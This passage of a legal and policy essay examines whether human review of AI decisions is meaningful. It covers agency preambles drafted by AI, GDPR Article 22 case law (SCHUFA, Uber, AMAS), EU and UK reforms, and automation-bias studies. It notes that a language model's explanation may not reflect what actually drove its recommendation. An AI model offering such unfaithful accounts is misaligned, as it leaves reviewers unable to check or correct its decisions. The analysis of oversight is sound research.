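The question is harder when the AI does the job well. Suppose the AI in the grain silo example also reads 6,000 public comments, recommends a dust limit and writes a 180-page preamble. The preamble's citations are correct, it covers all the alternatives, and it answers every significant comment fairly. The head of the agency spends twenty minutes reading a four-page summary, finds it convincing and signs the rule, and a silo owner then sues.

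Under current law, the agency should win on the quality of its reasons. The preamble passes each of the *State Farm* tests. The agency adopted it before acting, which satisfies the narrow reading of *Chenery*. The administrator had no other motive to hide, so *Commerce* doesn't help the silo owner either.

Officials have also long adopted other people's words as their own. Agency heads don't write their own preambles, and many surely sign long ones after reading only a summary. Trial judges sometimes go further and copy their findings from the winning side's proposed draft. In *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City* (1985), the Supreme Court criticised that practice but held that the findings were still the trial court's own. It is not obvious why an administrator can't do the same with text from an AI, which, unlike a litigant, has no money at stake.

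McMahon's rule about adopted classifications arguably supports the same conclusion. She used it to stop the government from disowning bad classifications, but if an agency must answer for the AI mistakes it adopts, it seems odd to deny it the benefit of an AI's good reasons. The public also benefits, because the silo owner gets a full answer to his objection and a text that a court can check.

The case against letting an agency adopt an AI's reasons starts from why courts trust written reasons. Before AI, a thorough explanation was decent evidence that people at the agency had worked through the problem, because it was hard to produce otherwise. Writing the explanation also sometimes changed the decision. An official who tries to explain why a limit shouldn't be stricter may find that she can't, and then change the limit. An AI will write fluent pages justifying either the current limit or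 a stricter one, so a court can learn little about the care behind the choice from an explanation's length or apparent effort.

The comparison with staff is also imperfect because an agency engineer who drafts the section on ventilation understands it, even if the administrator doesn't, and can object if the final figure makes no sense. With the AI's preamble, there may be nobody at the agency who could explain the limit without looking it up. Under *State Farm*, courts let an agency's choices stand partly because they may reflect its expertise. If no expert at the agency applied that expertise, a court has less reason to defer, and the broad reading of *Chenery* would give it grounds to send the rule back.

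It is also hard to call the reasons genuine, because a language model's explanation is more text that the model has produced and need not describe what led to the recommendation. The phrase "focuses on veterans" can't explain why ChatGPT treated the West Texas programme differently, since the Chinese American project was also about veterans. The silo preamble might be accurate about dust but omit that the recommendation depended on how somebody had worded the prompt. A court could reply that the reasons need only be the administrator's, and that she believed them. That reply works for the reasons in the four-page summary but is less convincing for the other 176 pages.

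These objections seem right about what the law should require, but most of them have little support in current judicial practice. The silo owner's better argument is probably the statutory one about subdelegation. Even that argument is much weaker if an agency official examined the trade-off between cost and safety and could have changed the answer, whether or not she wrote any of the preamble.

The silo owner would also have trouble proving any of this, since the finished preamble doesn't show how long the administrator spent on it. In the NEH case, the absurd rationales were some of the best evidence that nobody had reviewed them. Accurate reasons wouldn't provide that evidence, so an official who barely reads what she signs becomes harder to catch as AI drafting improves.

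## What does the right against solely automated decisions forbid?

Article 22 of the GDPR forbids an organisation from making an important decision about a person without meaningful human involvement, unless one of three exceptions applies. A signature is not enough if the person signing merely passes on the machine's answer. This requirement is stricter than the American rulings that accept an official's nearly automatic approval. But the article protects only individuals, so a company could let an AI choose its mergers, budget and strategy without breaching it. The EU is considering a rewrite of the article, and Britain has replaced its version with a more permissive one.

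### What counts as a solely automated decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which has the final say on EU law, interpreted Article 22 of the GDPR in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as *SCHUFA*. It was the first ruling on the article's scope, according to the London barristers' chambers Cloisters in *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*. The Court held that the article applies only if three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is "based solely on automated processing", and it has legal effects on the person or affects them "similarly significantly".

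The Court interpreted "decision" broadly, and it can include even a number, such as a credit score. The GDPR's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment with no human intervention.

Automated processing often takes the form of profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things such as someone's work performance, health or reliability. The article also covers automated decisions that don't involve profiling, such as fining drivers based on speed camera readings.

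A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights, for example by cancelling a contract or refusing a benefit. "Similarly significant" effects are harder to define. In joint guidelines issued in 2018, the EU's data protection regulators included decisions affecting a person's finances, health care, education or chances of getting a job, but not most targeted advertising. The threshold may be fairly low. In one Austrian dispute, which later reached the CJEU, the decision was a refusal to sell a customer a mobile phone contract for €10 a month.

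### A ban or a right to object?

Lawyers disagreed for years about whether people must invoke this right for it to apply. On one reading they must, as with the right to object to junk mail, so a company may automate its decisions until somebody complains. The article's wording and placement support this reading, because it gives people a "right not to be subject to" such decisions and sits in a chapter about rights that individuals can exercise. On the other reading, the company breaks the law with its first automated decision, even if nobody complains.

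The structure of the article supports reading it as a ban rather than a right to object. Even when an exception applies, people can usually still demand that a human intervene. If the main rule only let people demand this, the exceptions would change very little. A right to object is also of little use to people who don't know that their rejection was automated.

The regulators treated the article as a ban in their guidelines, and the CJEU agreed in *SCHUFA*. It held that the article lays down "a prohibition in principle", which an organisation can breach even if nobody invokes it. An organisation therefore has to find an exception or involve a human before it starts making decisions.

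### Three exceptions and a human on request

An organisation may fully automate a decision about a person if this is necessary to make or perform a contract with them, if EU or national law authorises the decision and protects the person's interests, or if the person explicitly consents.

Regulators don't accept that automation is "necessary" if the organisation could achieve the same result less intrusively. They do acknowledge in their guidelines that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job may need software to do the initial screening. Employers can seldom rely on workers' consent, because regulators doubt that workers are free to refuse it.

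A law that authorises automated decisions must contain protections, which according to the CJEU include sound statistical methods, measures to correct errors and prevent discrimination, and at least a right to human intervention. The German court that referred *SCHUFA* seriously doubted that Germany's credit-scoring law qualified, because it regulated how companies use a score but not how an agency calculates one. The German and French rules on automated decisions by public authorities must also fit within this exception.

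Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can likewise contest the decision, give their view and ask for a human to intervene. The rules are tighter for sensitive data, such as health, ethnic origin or trade union membership. An organisation can base a solely automated decision on such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and it must have suitable safeguards.

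When an exception applies, the decision-maker can leave humans out until someone asks for a person to review the decision. For example, an online lender that meets the conditions could let software refuse 10,000 applicants and have an employee review only the cases of the forty who complain. This arrangement fits Huq's observation that a demand for a human decision is really about *when* humans take part.

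### Two reviewers at Uber

Under the regulators' guidelines, an organisation can't avoid the ban by adding a human at the end of the process if that person's part is "just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the machine's profiles without any real influence on the result, regulators still treat the decision as solely automated. Their standard resembles informed review, although it doesn't specify how long a review should take.

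The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard to Uber in April 2023. Uber had blocked drivers in Britain and Portugal from its app after its software detected what looked like fraud. The drivers wanted to know how Uber had reached these decisions, but the GDPR entitled them to an explanation of the logic only if the decisions were solely automated. Uber answered that specialists in its risk team had investigated each case, and that two of them had to agree before it closed an account.

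A lower court had accepted that answer in 2021, but the appeal court rejected it because Uber had not shown that its staff's involvement was much more than symbolic. For instance, Uber had not explained the reviewers' qualifications. In a companion case, the court ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to explain automated decisions, including the fraud probability scores it assigned to its drivers. Uber did not fully comply with the ruling against it, and later that year a Dutch court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

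Uber's use of two reviewers was a better safeguard than a single official's signature only if at least one of them reviewed the decision substantively, and Uber had to prove what they did. In American administrative law, by contrast, the person challenging the decision usually bears that burden.

### When the recommendation is the decision

The result in the Uber case depended on what the human reviewers had done. *SCHUFA* offers another way to challenge a decision, which can work even if nobody knows how carefully the human reviewed it.

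SCHUFA, a German credit agency, predicts how likely people are to repay a loan by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics, and sells the resulting scores to lenders. A lender turned down a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and for some of it to be erased. The agency told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

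The CJEU held that the credit score was itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The Court worried that companies could otherwise circumvent Article 22 by having an agency calculate the score and a bank decide on the loan. The agency would owe applicants no explanation because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not give one because it generally didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

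The same reasoning can apply to a recommendation that a human formally approves. Suppose a housing association buys an AI system that marks each applicant "accept" or "reject". An officer spends a minute on each file, signs, and follows the system 98 times out of 100. An applicant who relied on the guidelines would have to argue that the officer's review was a token gesture. Under *SCHUFA*, she can argue instead that the officer drew strongly on the mark. If she is right, the mark was itself the decision, and no human took part in making it because the officer signed only afterwards.

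The European judges treated the score as a decision because banks nearly always followed a low one. The US Supreme Court, by contrast, gave little weight to a low rejection rate in its telephone fund ruling.

However, Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for commentary on constitutional law, stressed that SCHUFA's score counted as a decision because of a "factual finding" about the banks' behaviour. The same score might not count as one if a bank often lends to people with low scores. A commentary on Mondaq adds that the rules don't apply if a person at the bank makes the decision after "real reflection and deliberation".

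If a system is very accurate, an officer who checks each file thoroughly will agree with it nearly every time, and so will one who agrees out of habit. The CJEU didn't explain how to tell the two apart. The sensible approach is to treat a high agreement rate as a reason to ask for more evidence, such as how long the officer spent on each file and the reasons for the few disagreements.

The ruling's concern about circumvention also arose from a situation with three parties. One of the Court's reasons doesn't apply to a company that builds and runs its own AI, because that company can't say that somebody else has the explanation. But the danger that it will disguise a decision as a preparatory step is much the same, and Austrian courts have applied the test to a public body whose own staff used its own algorithm.

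### Proving that somebody relied on the score

Outsiders rarely know how much a lender relied on a score. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the German regional court LG Bayreuth held that if a business pays for an agency's services, there is a rebuttable presumption that the score decisively influenced its decision, even though the business formally decides for itself.

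The idea is a reasonable starting point because businesses seldom pay for advice they ignore. If other courts adopt it and extend it beyond credit scores, an employer that pays for an AI's rankings of job candidates might have to show that its managers do more than follow them.

Austria's highest administrative court has been less generous. In April 2021 a man asked a credit agency what data it held on him. Two years earlier, a mail-order company whose system could automatically refuse customers the option to pay later had looked up his score. A lower court thought this was enough to require an explanation from the agency, because the score was a decisive factor in how such companies treated their customers. The agency objected that it should not have to give one merely because it might "somehow, somewhere, at some time" have contributed to an automated decision.

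The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) agreed with the agency and annulled the ruling on 11 June 2026. The lower court had not established that any particular decision about the man was made, and the possibility of one was not enough. The Bayreuth presumption would not have solved this problem, because it concerns how much a score influenced a decision, not whether one was made. People who never receive an offer may struggle to identify the decision they need to challenge.

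### Review that did count

An Austrian ruling of 1 September 2025 gives a fairly detailed example of human involvement that satisfies Article 22. Austria's public employment service had developed an algorithm, AMAS, to predict each job seeker's chances of finding work. It used nine kinds of data, including age, gender, education, health and care responsibilities, to sort people into three groups. People in the group with the lowest predicted chances could still get most forms of support, but not expensive specialised training.

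The data protection authority banned the system in August 2020. The employment service appealed and won, but shortly after *SCHUFA* the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023) sent the case back for reconsideration. The Federal Administrative Court then ruled for the employment service again.

PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* describes the court's reasons. An adviser always interviewed the job seeker before assessing them, and was "authorized or even obliged to deviate" from the score where it was wrong. Advisers were trained to look for things the algorithm missed, such as debts, housing problems and motivation. They could see an explanation of each classification and ask a colleague in their office to check any they doubted. Once an adviser had corrected a score, the software could not change it back. The service also monitored corrections so it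 could step in if an adviser accepted every score.

This goes well beyond what Uber could show. The reviewers had met the person, so they had information the software lacked. They could also act on that information, since the correction stood.

The evidence about what advisers did is less convincing. The data protection authority cited expert reports that people tend to adopt an algorithm's recommendations, and the court replied that there were "no indications" of this, given the instructions and controls. But the system had been suspended since January 2021, before the service could make it compulsory, so the court was largely judging how the system was designed to be used. Figures from the pilot on how often advisers changed a score would have been better evidence than the training materials.

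According to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), the authority could still attempt an extraordinary appeal. The employment service gained little in practice. The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool* reports that it had to delete the system's data years ago and that the project has permanently ended.

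### What the person must be told

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision. The CJEU explained what that means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the case about the €10 phone contract. The operator had refused the customer because of an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit rating firm. An Austrian court found that the firm broke the law by not explaining the assessment properly, and another court then asked the CJEU what a proper explanation would contain.

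According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a summary of the February 2025 judgment, the firm must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets the customer understand which of his data it used and how. It may help to tell him how much a change in his data would have altered the result, for example that he would have passed with one fewer unpaid bill. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because few customers could understand it.

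Firms can't refuse an explanation merely by calling their methods trade secrets, as SCHUFA did. They must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the firm's interests against the customer's. National law can't impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets.

The words "actually applied" could cause trouble for companies that let a language model make decisions, because the model's own explanation may not describe how it reached them. A credit agency with a conventional scoring formula can change one figure, run the formula again and report the difference. A company could run the same test on a language model, but the answer might also change with the wording of the prompt, and the company would have to disclose that.

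### A layoff plan on both sides of the line

These protections cover individuals whose data an organisation uses, and the example of the manufacturer with four factories shows how much that leaves out. Its AI system recommended closing one factory and moving the work elsewhere. Suppose that factory employs 400 people and the other three need 60 of them. The company also asks the AI to choose which 60 to transfer, and will dismiss the rest.

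Suppose an AI uses each factory's totals to decide which one a company will close, and a director approves the decision only as a formality. The decision will end hundreds of jobs, but Article 22 of the GDPR does not forbid it, because the AI compared factories and did not use any worker's personal data to make a decision about that worker. The director may be failing in her duties, but she generally owes those to the company rather than to the workers. European employment law requires the company to consult workers' representatives before large layoffs, but it does not require a human to choose the factory.

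Choosing the 60 is different. The AI ranks all 400 workers by output, absences and how long it expects them to stay. A personnel manager receives the list on a Friday afternoon and approves it in twenty minutes. Losing a job is plainly a legal effect, and regulators would probably consider a review this brief a token gesture. The ranking itself could also be a decision under *SCHUFA*, because the manager followed it completely.

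The exceptions are unlikely to help the company. A manager could choose 60 people out of 400 within a few days, so automation isn't necessary, and the workers can't freely consent. Unless a national law authorises the practice, the company has broken the ban. If the absence records reveal illnesses, it must also follow the stricter rules on health data.

The company could comply by giving the manager a week to review the ranking. She speaks to the supervisors and to the workers near the cut-off, and learns that a welder missed two months because his daughter was in hospital. She also finds that the output figures are unfair to people who train apprentices. Using the ranking as one input to her judgment, she replaces 11 names and can explain why she kept the other 49.

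Article 22 therefore requires a human to do real work in choosing the 60 workers, but not in deciding on the factory closure, a merger, a research budget or a plan to leave a country. An AI could make all four of the latter decisions and no individual could use Article 22 to object, even though the effects on people's lives could be far larger than those of a refused phone contract.

The line between business decisions and decisions about individuals is not always clear. If the AI picked the factory by predicting each worker's future sick leave, the workers could argue that it had used their data to make a decision about them. If an AI abolishes the post of the company's only night-shift accountant, a court might well treat that as a decision about the accountant, even if the AI never named them. But these arguments extend the article only a little, to business decisions that depend on information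 about particular people, and don't make it a rule about who runs the company.

### The Commission's rewrite

In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed changing Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The change would replace the "right not to be subject to" solely automated decisions with a rule that organisations may make such decisions only in the three situations where they already can. It would also make the contract exception easier to use, because a decision could count as necessary even if a human could have made it.

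EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this moves the article away from "a prohibition with limited exceptions". The new wording may matter less than EDRi fears, since the word "only" would still rule out decisions outside the exceptions. The change to the contract exception matters more, because an online lender would no longer have to explain why an employee couldn't have assessed the application. The manufacturer would gain less, because dismissing people is hard to describe as necessary for performing their contracts, whether a person or a machine selects them.

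The member states' governments, which have to agree the law with the European Parliament, apparently disliked the idea. In February 2026 they began work on a first compromise, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the draft removed several changes, including the one to the structure of Article 22. EDRi welcomed that removal in *The Digital Omnibus*.

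The governments settled their negotiating position on 21 October, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. Neither White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* nor The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) mentions Article 22 among the changes, which suggests that the position still leaves out the rewrite of that article.

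It could still return. Negotiations can't start until Parliament has its own position. The privacy campaign group noyb counted more than 1,000 proposed amendments on data protection and online privacy in *Ranking* (2026). For now, the existing article applies unchanged.

Other parts of the package could weaken Article 22 indirectly. The Brussels Times reports that the governments want to make it easier for organisations to handle "unfounded or excessive" requests under the GDPR. The Uber drivers used GDPR requests to find out how the company had treated them. A European Trade Union Institute study, described by Muna Turki on netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* page, concludes that the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data rights. If organisations can turn away more requests, people will find it harder to discover that software made a decision about them, even though the ban is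 intact.

The Commission also proposed amending the AI Act, the EU's separate law on AI systems, which has its own rules on human oversight. Parliament announced its approval in *AI Act* (2026), a June press release. The amendment is already in force, but it did not rewrite Article 22.

### Britain's wider permission

Britain kept the GDPR as domestic law when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". This definition puts into statute roughly what the European regulators had written in their guidelines.

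The Act doesn't set out what a reviewer has to do, but anyone applying its definition must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. Ministers can make regulations that specify when human involvement counts as meaningful, and could use them to require proper review or to accept quite a light check. British courts may take *SCHUFA* into account but don't have to follow it, because the CJEU decided it after Britain had left the EU.

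The larger change is that Britain now generally allows significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, whereas the EU prohibits them unless an exception applies. The British organisation needs an ordinary legal ground for using the data and must provide safeguards. It must tell people about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and have a human intervene if they ask. The old approach remains mainly for sensitive data, which organisations normally can't use for these decisions without explicit consent or a basis in law.

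A British manufacturer could therefore let its AI choose the 60 workers to dismiss based on their output figures, provided it told them and offered a human review afterwards. It would need to keep health records out of the ranking or meet the stricter conditions. An employment tribunal could still find the dismissals unfair, but its decision would depend on how reasonably the company had treated its workers, not on whether software had made the list.

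The British version gives companies less reason to employ reviewers, whether token or real, because a company that wants its software to decide can usually say so openly. The personnel manager would no longer have to spend a week with the supervisors, and the welder would have to request human review himself after learning that he had lost his job.

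## Do human reviewers change what the machine proposes?

Human reviewers often leave a machine's proposal unchanged, and the changes they make don't reliably improve it. Review works best when the reviewer has information the machine lacks, has time to use it, and is good at the task.

The usual worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Two well-known cases, from Polish job centres and an American insurer, seem to fit this pattern but don't prove that the reviewers were biased, because anyone with one second to decide, or no other evidence to look at, would accept almost any output.

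### Poland's three categories

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined what help they could apply for. A clerk interviewed each person at a computer, and the system scored every answer and personal detail from 0 to 8, according to GISWatch. The clerk had to choose from fixed answers, although the questions looked open. A question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 possible answers, according to HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research. The system put 2% of people in the first category, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

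The system was meant to advise the clerks, who could override the category but very rarely did. They may have trusted the score too much, or they may have agreed with it. They also had little to gain from correcting a category, because a clerk who moved someone to a better one might still have had no place to give them. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) describes job centres with too few staff and very little to offer. In 2011, before profiling began, fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people got a place on an employment programme.

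Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur also compared the algorithm with the law it was supposed to apply, and found differences that went well beyond what programming required. Officials, mostly at the labour ministry, had made policy choices while the system was being developed. A clerk could correct a person's category but could not change the formula, so even a diligent clerk would have left those choices in place.

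Unemployed people could do little to correct the results either. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, found that profiling shut many of them out of employment programmes and deprived them of a right of appeal. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group that collected statistics from 100 job centres, recommended introducing a right of appeal. A later government withdrew the system after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that it violated data protection standards. The Tribunal ruled on procedural grounds, and its decision did not depend on how clerks had used the scores.

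### 1.2 seconds a claim

Many American states require a health insurer to have a doctor review a claim before rejecting it on medical grounds. Cigna, one of the largest insurers, uses software called PxDx to check whether a test matches the patient's diagnosis. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors signed off on denying the mismatched claims in batches, without opening the patients' files. In two months of 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000, which would have taken about 40 hours at that pace.

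Cost explains much of this. A nurse and a doctor handled each ordinary denial, which could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay for inexpensive tests. The review requirement had therefore protected patients even when nobody reviewed their claims, because it made denials expensive. Signing denials in batches kept the doctor's signature but removed most of the expense. In 2014 Cigna considered adding to the batch process a nerve test that it had been paying for without question. It expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, and it added the test.

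Cigna also estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so the doctors would seldom learn of their mistakes. Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, appealed the denial of a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor seems to have given the case more than a token review, but still upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. He could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, a reviewer from outside the company read his records and found the test justified.

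Cigna (2023) responded that the media had misrepresented a process meant to pay doctors faster. In a longer statement, it said that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, applies only after treatment, and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. Doctors review the rest in batches of no more than 50, according to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*. The 94% figure doesn't address the complaint, which is about the claims that the software did not pay. Cigna's argument that PxDx is simple code matching and not AI is stronger. A doctor who sees only two mismatched codes has nothing to judge, and having ten minutes instead of one second wouldn't help unless she also opened the file.

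Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their health plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd allowed a claim for breach of fiduciary duty to proceed, rejecting the idea that it was enough for a medical director to "push[] the button", as Courthouse News reported. He was ruling on the patients' allegations, which had not been proven. He also dismissed some claims, including those of three patients who had no evidence to counter Cigna's sworn evidence that PxDx had not processed their bills, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025).

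Cigna (2025) has since denied in court that PxDx is an "algorithm". By August 2026 it had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and the trial was scheduled for November 2027, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). A similar class action is under way in Connecticut. Neither case has yet produced a finding on whether the reviews were adequate.

Another Cigna doctor's experience suggests that reviewers can catch errors when they open the file. Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, interviewed Debby Day, who found wrong names, wrong body parts and wrong diseases in files that nurses had prepared. In one case a newborn needed an epilepsy evaluation, but the nurse had listed the mother as the patient. Day corrected the mistake, which would almost certainly have led to a denial. She said her bosses told her to work faster. Cigna's dashboards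 allowed four minutes for approving a treatment in advance, according to the version of the article republished by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance. Day was correcting people's errors, not a machine's, but a doctor with four minutes to check an AI's summary would have the same difficulty.

### Professionals who overruled a fair AI

Experiments can separate bias from haste because the researchers know what the machine got wrong. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the largest such experiment on professionals. The study, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany.

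The researchers first had 528 members of the public add up numbers and play a game in which they could repay a loan. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of these "applicants" and chose whom to hire or lend to, earning more if the chosen applicant did well. Some professionals had no AI. Others had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" one that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told the professionals which kind they had and warned that relying on the generic AI could lead them to discriminate.

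In an experiment reported by the European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025), participants were as likely to follow a generic AI that discriminated as a fair one. Without an AI, they tended to favour women. The fair AI removed that preference, while the generic AI reversed it and also made participants less likely to choose Italians. The Lab concluded that human oversight is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

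Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The professionals gave up much of the AI's accuracy but still adopted some of its prejudice. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for guidance on when to override the AI.

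People may also follow advice selectively, when it suits what they already believe. Gaudeul and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who ran three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 people received a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. In the second, 904 people took part, and they were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert.

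The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, did not show this selective pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal over discriminatory investigations of Dutch childcare benefits had made officials more alert. If so, reviewers can learn to be careful.

### Checking a language model

A language model gives reviewers a fluent argument as well as a score. The argument could help them find errors, or it could make the errors more convincing. In two experiments from 2025, reviewers deferred considerably to the model.

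In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and advice from ChatGPT. All the doctors had taken 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate an AI's output critically. Half of them received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Their diagnostic accuracy averaged 73%, compared with 85% for the doctors who received unaltered advice. The training did not fully protect them from the errors, though they must have resisted some of the flawed advice, since copying three wrong diagnoses out of six would probably have lowered their average by far more than 12 points.

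In Wilson and colleagues' *No Thoughts Just AI*, 528 people screened job applicants with recommendations from simulated AI models. Participants chose applicants of different races at equal rates when they had no AI or an unbiased one. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. They deferred much more than the European professionals did, perhaps because they had less hiring experience and no financial stake in their choices.

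*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, mostly on older kinds of AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, but the combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI at the task. In one experiment on identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In another on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%.

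### When review adds errors

A little arithmetic shows how a conscientious reviewer can make an accurate system worse. Suppose the AI errs at rate *e*. The reviewer catches and corrects a share *d* of its errors, but also wrongly overrides a share *f* of its correct answers. The final error rate is then

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

If an AI gets 5% of 1,000 cases wrong, it makes 50 errors. A reviewer who catches 20% of them corrects 10 and leaves 40. If she also changes 2% of the 950 correct answers to wrong ones, she adds 19 errors. The total is then 59, so her review raises the error rate from 5% to 5.9%.

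Review reduces errors only if the reviewer fixes more answers than she spoils, which means *ed* must be greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. With this reviewer, the AI would have to be wrong more than about 9% of the time for review to help. The table adds a more careful reviewer, who catches 60% of errors and spoils 1% of correct answers. All these numbers are made up for illustration.

| AI's error rate | After the weak reviewer | After the careful reviewer |
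|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.6% | 8.8% |
| 5% | 5.9% | 3.0% |
| 1% | 2.8% | 1.4% |

The bottom row matters most as AI improves. When the AI is right 99 times in 100, even the careful reviewer does slightly more harm than good, because she has few errors to catch and many correct answers she could wrongly change. In practice *d* and *f* would change too. The remaining errors may be the most plausible ones, which would lower *d*, but a reviewer who trusts the AI may interfere less, which would lower *f*.

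The formula counts all errors equally, but the law often shouldn't. If letting an error through does ten times as much harm as spoiling a correct answer, even the weak reviewer is worth having at a 5% error rate, since the 10 errors she catches outweigh the 19 answers she spoils. An organisation can also send her only the cases where the AI is most likely to be wrong, which raises *e* for the cases she sees and leaves her more time for each. HIIG's study of lending, for example, found human judgment most valuable in ambiguous cases.

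### What an override rate can't show

The rate at which reviewers overrule the machine does not measure how many of its mistakes they miss. Lawyers and regulators often ask for this rate because it is usually logged. Suppose two benefits offices each handle 1,000 claims and override the AI on 10 of them, a rate of 1%. In the first office, the AI made 10 mistakes and the staff caught them all. In the second, it made 200 and the staff caught 10, so 190 errors remain.

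The Polish figures can't separate deference from accuracy unless we also know how often the system was wrong. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska point out in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd* that outsiders often can't find this out because they have no access to the algorithm. An agency could have experienced staff decide a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's answers, then compare the results. This would cost money, and experienced staff also make mistakes, but the agency would learn far more than it can from the log.

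A high override rate isn't reassuring either. The professionals in the European experiment constantly departed from the AI's advice and mostly lost money by doing so. The weak reviewer overrides 29 answers in her 1,000 cases, and 19 of those overrides are wrong.

Overrides can also go unrecorded. A clerk who disagrees with a category might change an answer in the interview until the system produces the category she wants, and the log would then show perfect agreement. Still, an override rate of zero can be fairly damning when other evidence also suggests that nobody reviewed the output properly, as with the humanities grants, where the two men running the review had not read the applications.

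### From claims to boardrooms

None of these studies tested company directors or ministers. Their findings probably apply best to decisions that leaders already approve in bulk. A minister who signs 200 licence renewals on a train is in much the same position as a Cigna doctor.

A board considering one merger should be better placed to catch errors, because it can spend a week on the AI's memo, hire a bank to check it and question the people who supplied the data. Directors can also change the company's policy, while the professionals in the European interviews were unwilling to challenge their employers' guidelines. But directors get little practice. A lender learns within a few years which borrowers repaid, whereas a board that closes a factory never finds out what would have happened if the factory had stayed open. Its members may have no way of learning whether they are good at overruling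 the AI.

Selective adherence may be a bigger danger with chief executives than with job centre staff, because a chief executive can choose what to ask the machine and whether to mention its answer. Krafton's chief executive already wanted to avoid a large payment when he asked a chatbot for a takeover plan. Such an executive uses the machine mainly to support a decision he has partly made, and a board that sees only the resulting memo won't know which questions he left out.

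The error model doesn't fit many of these decisions, because it applies only when each case has a correct answer. An AI can be wrong about next year's freight costs. But suppose it recommends closing the factory that earns least, and a director votes to keep it open because the town depends on it. She disagrees about what the company should give up, so her vote can't be counted as catching an error or making one, and an accuracy score can't show whether she was right.

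## Can a law make human review more than a signature?

A law can require more than a signature by specifying what a reviewer must know, examine and be able to change, as several recent laws do. But none of the five laws compared here sets a minimum time for a review, and enforcement depends mostly on public authorities that rarely observe reviews.

### Europe's design rule

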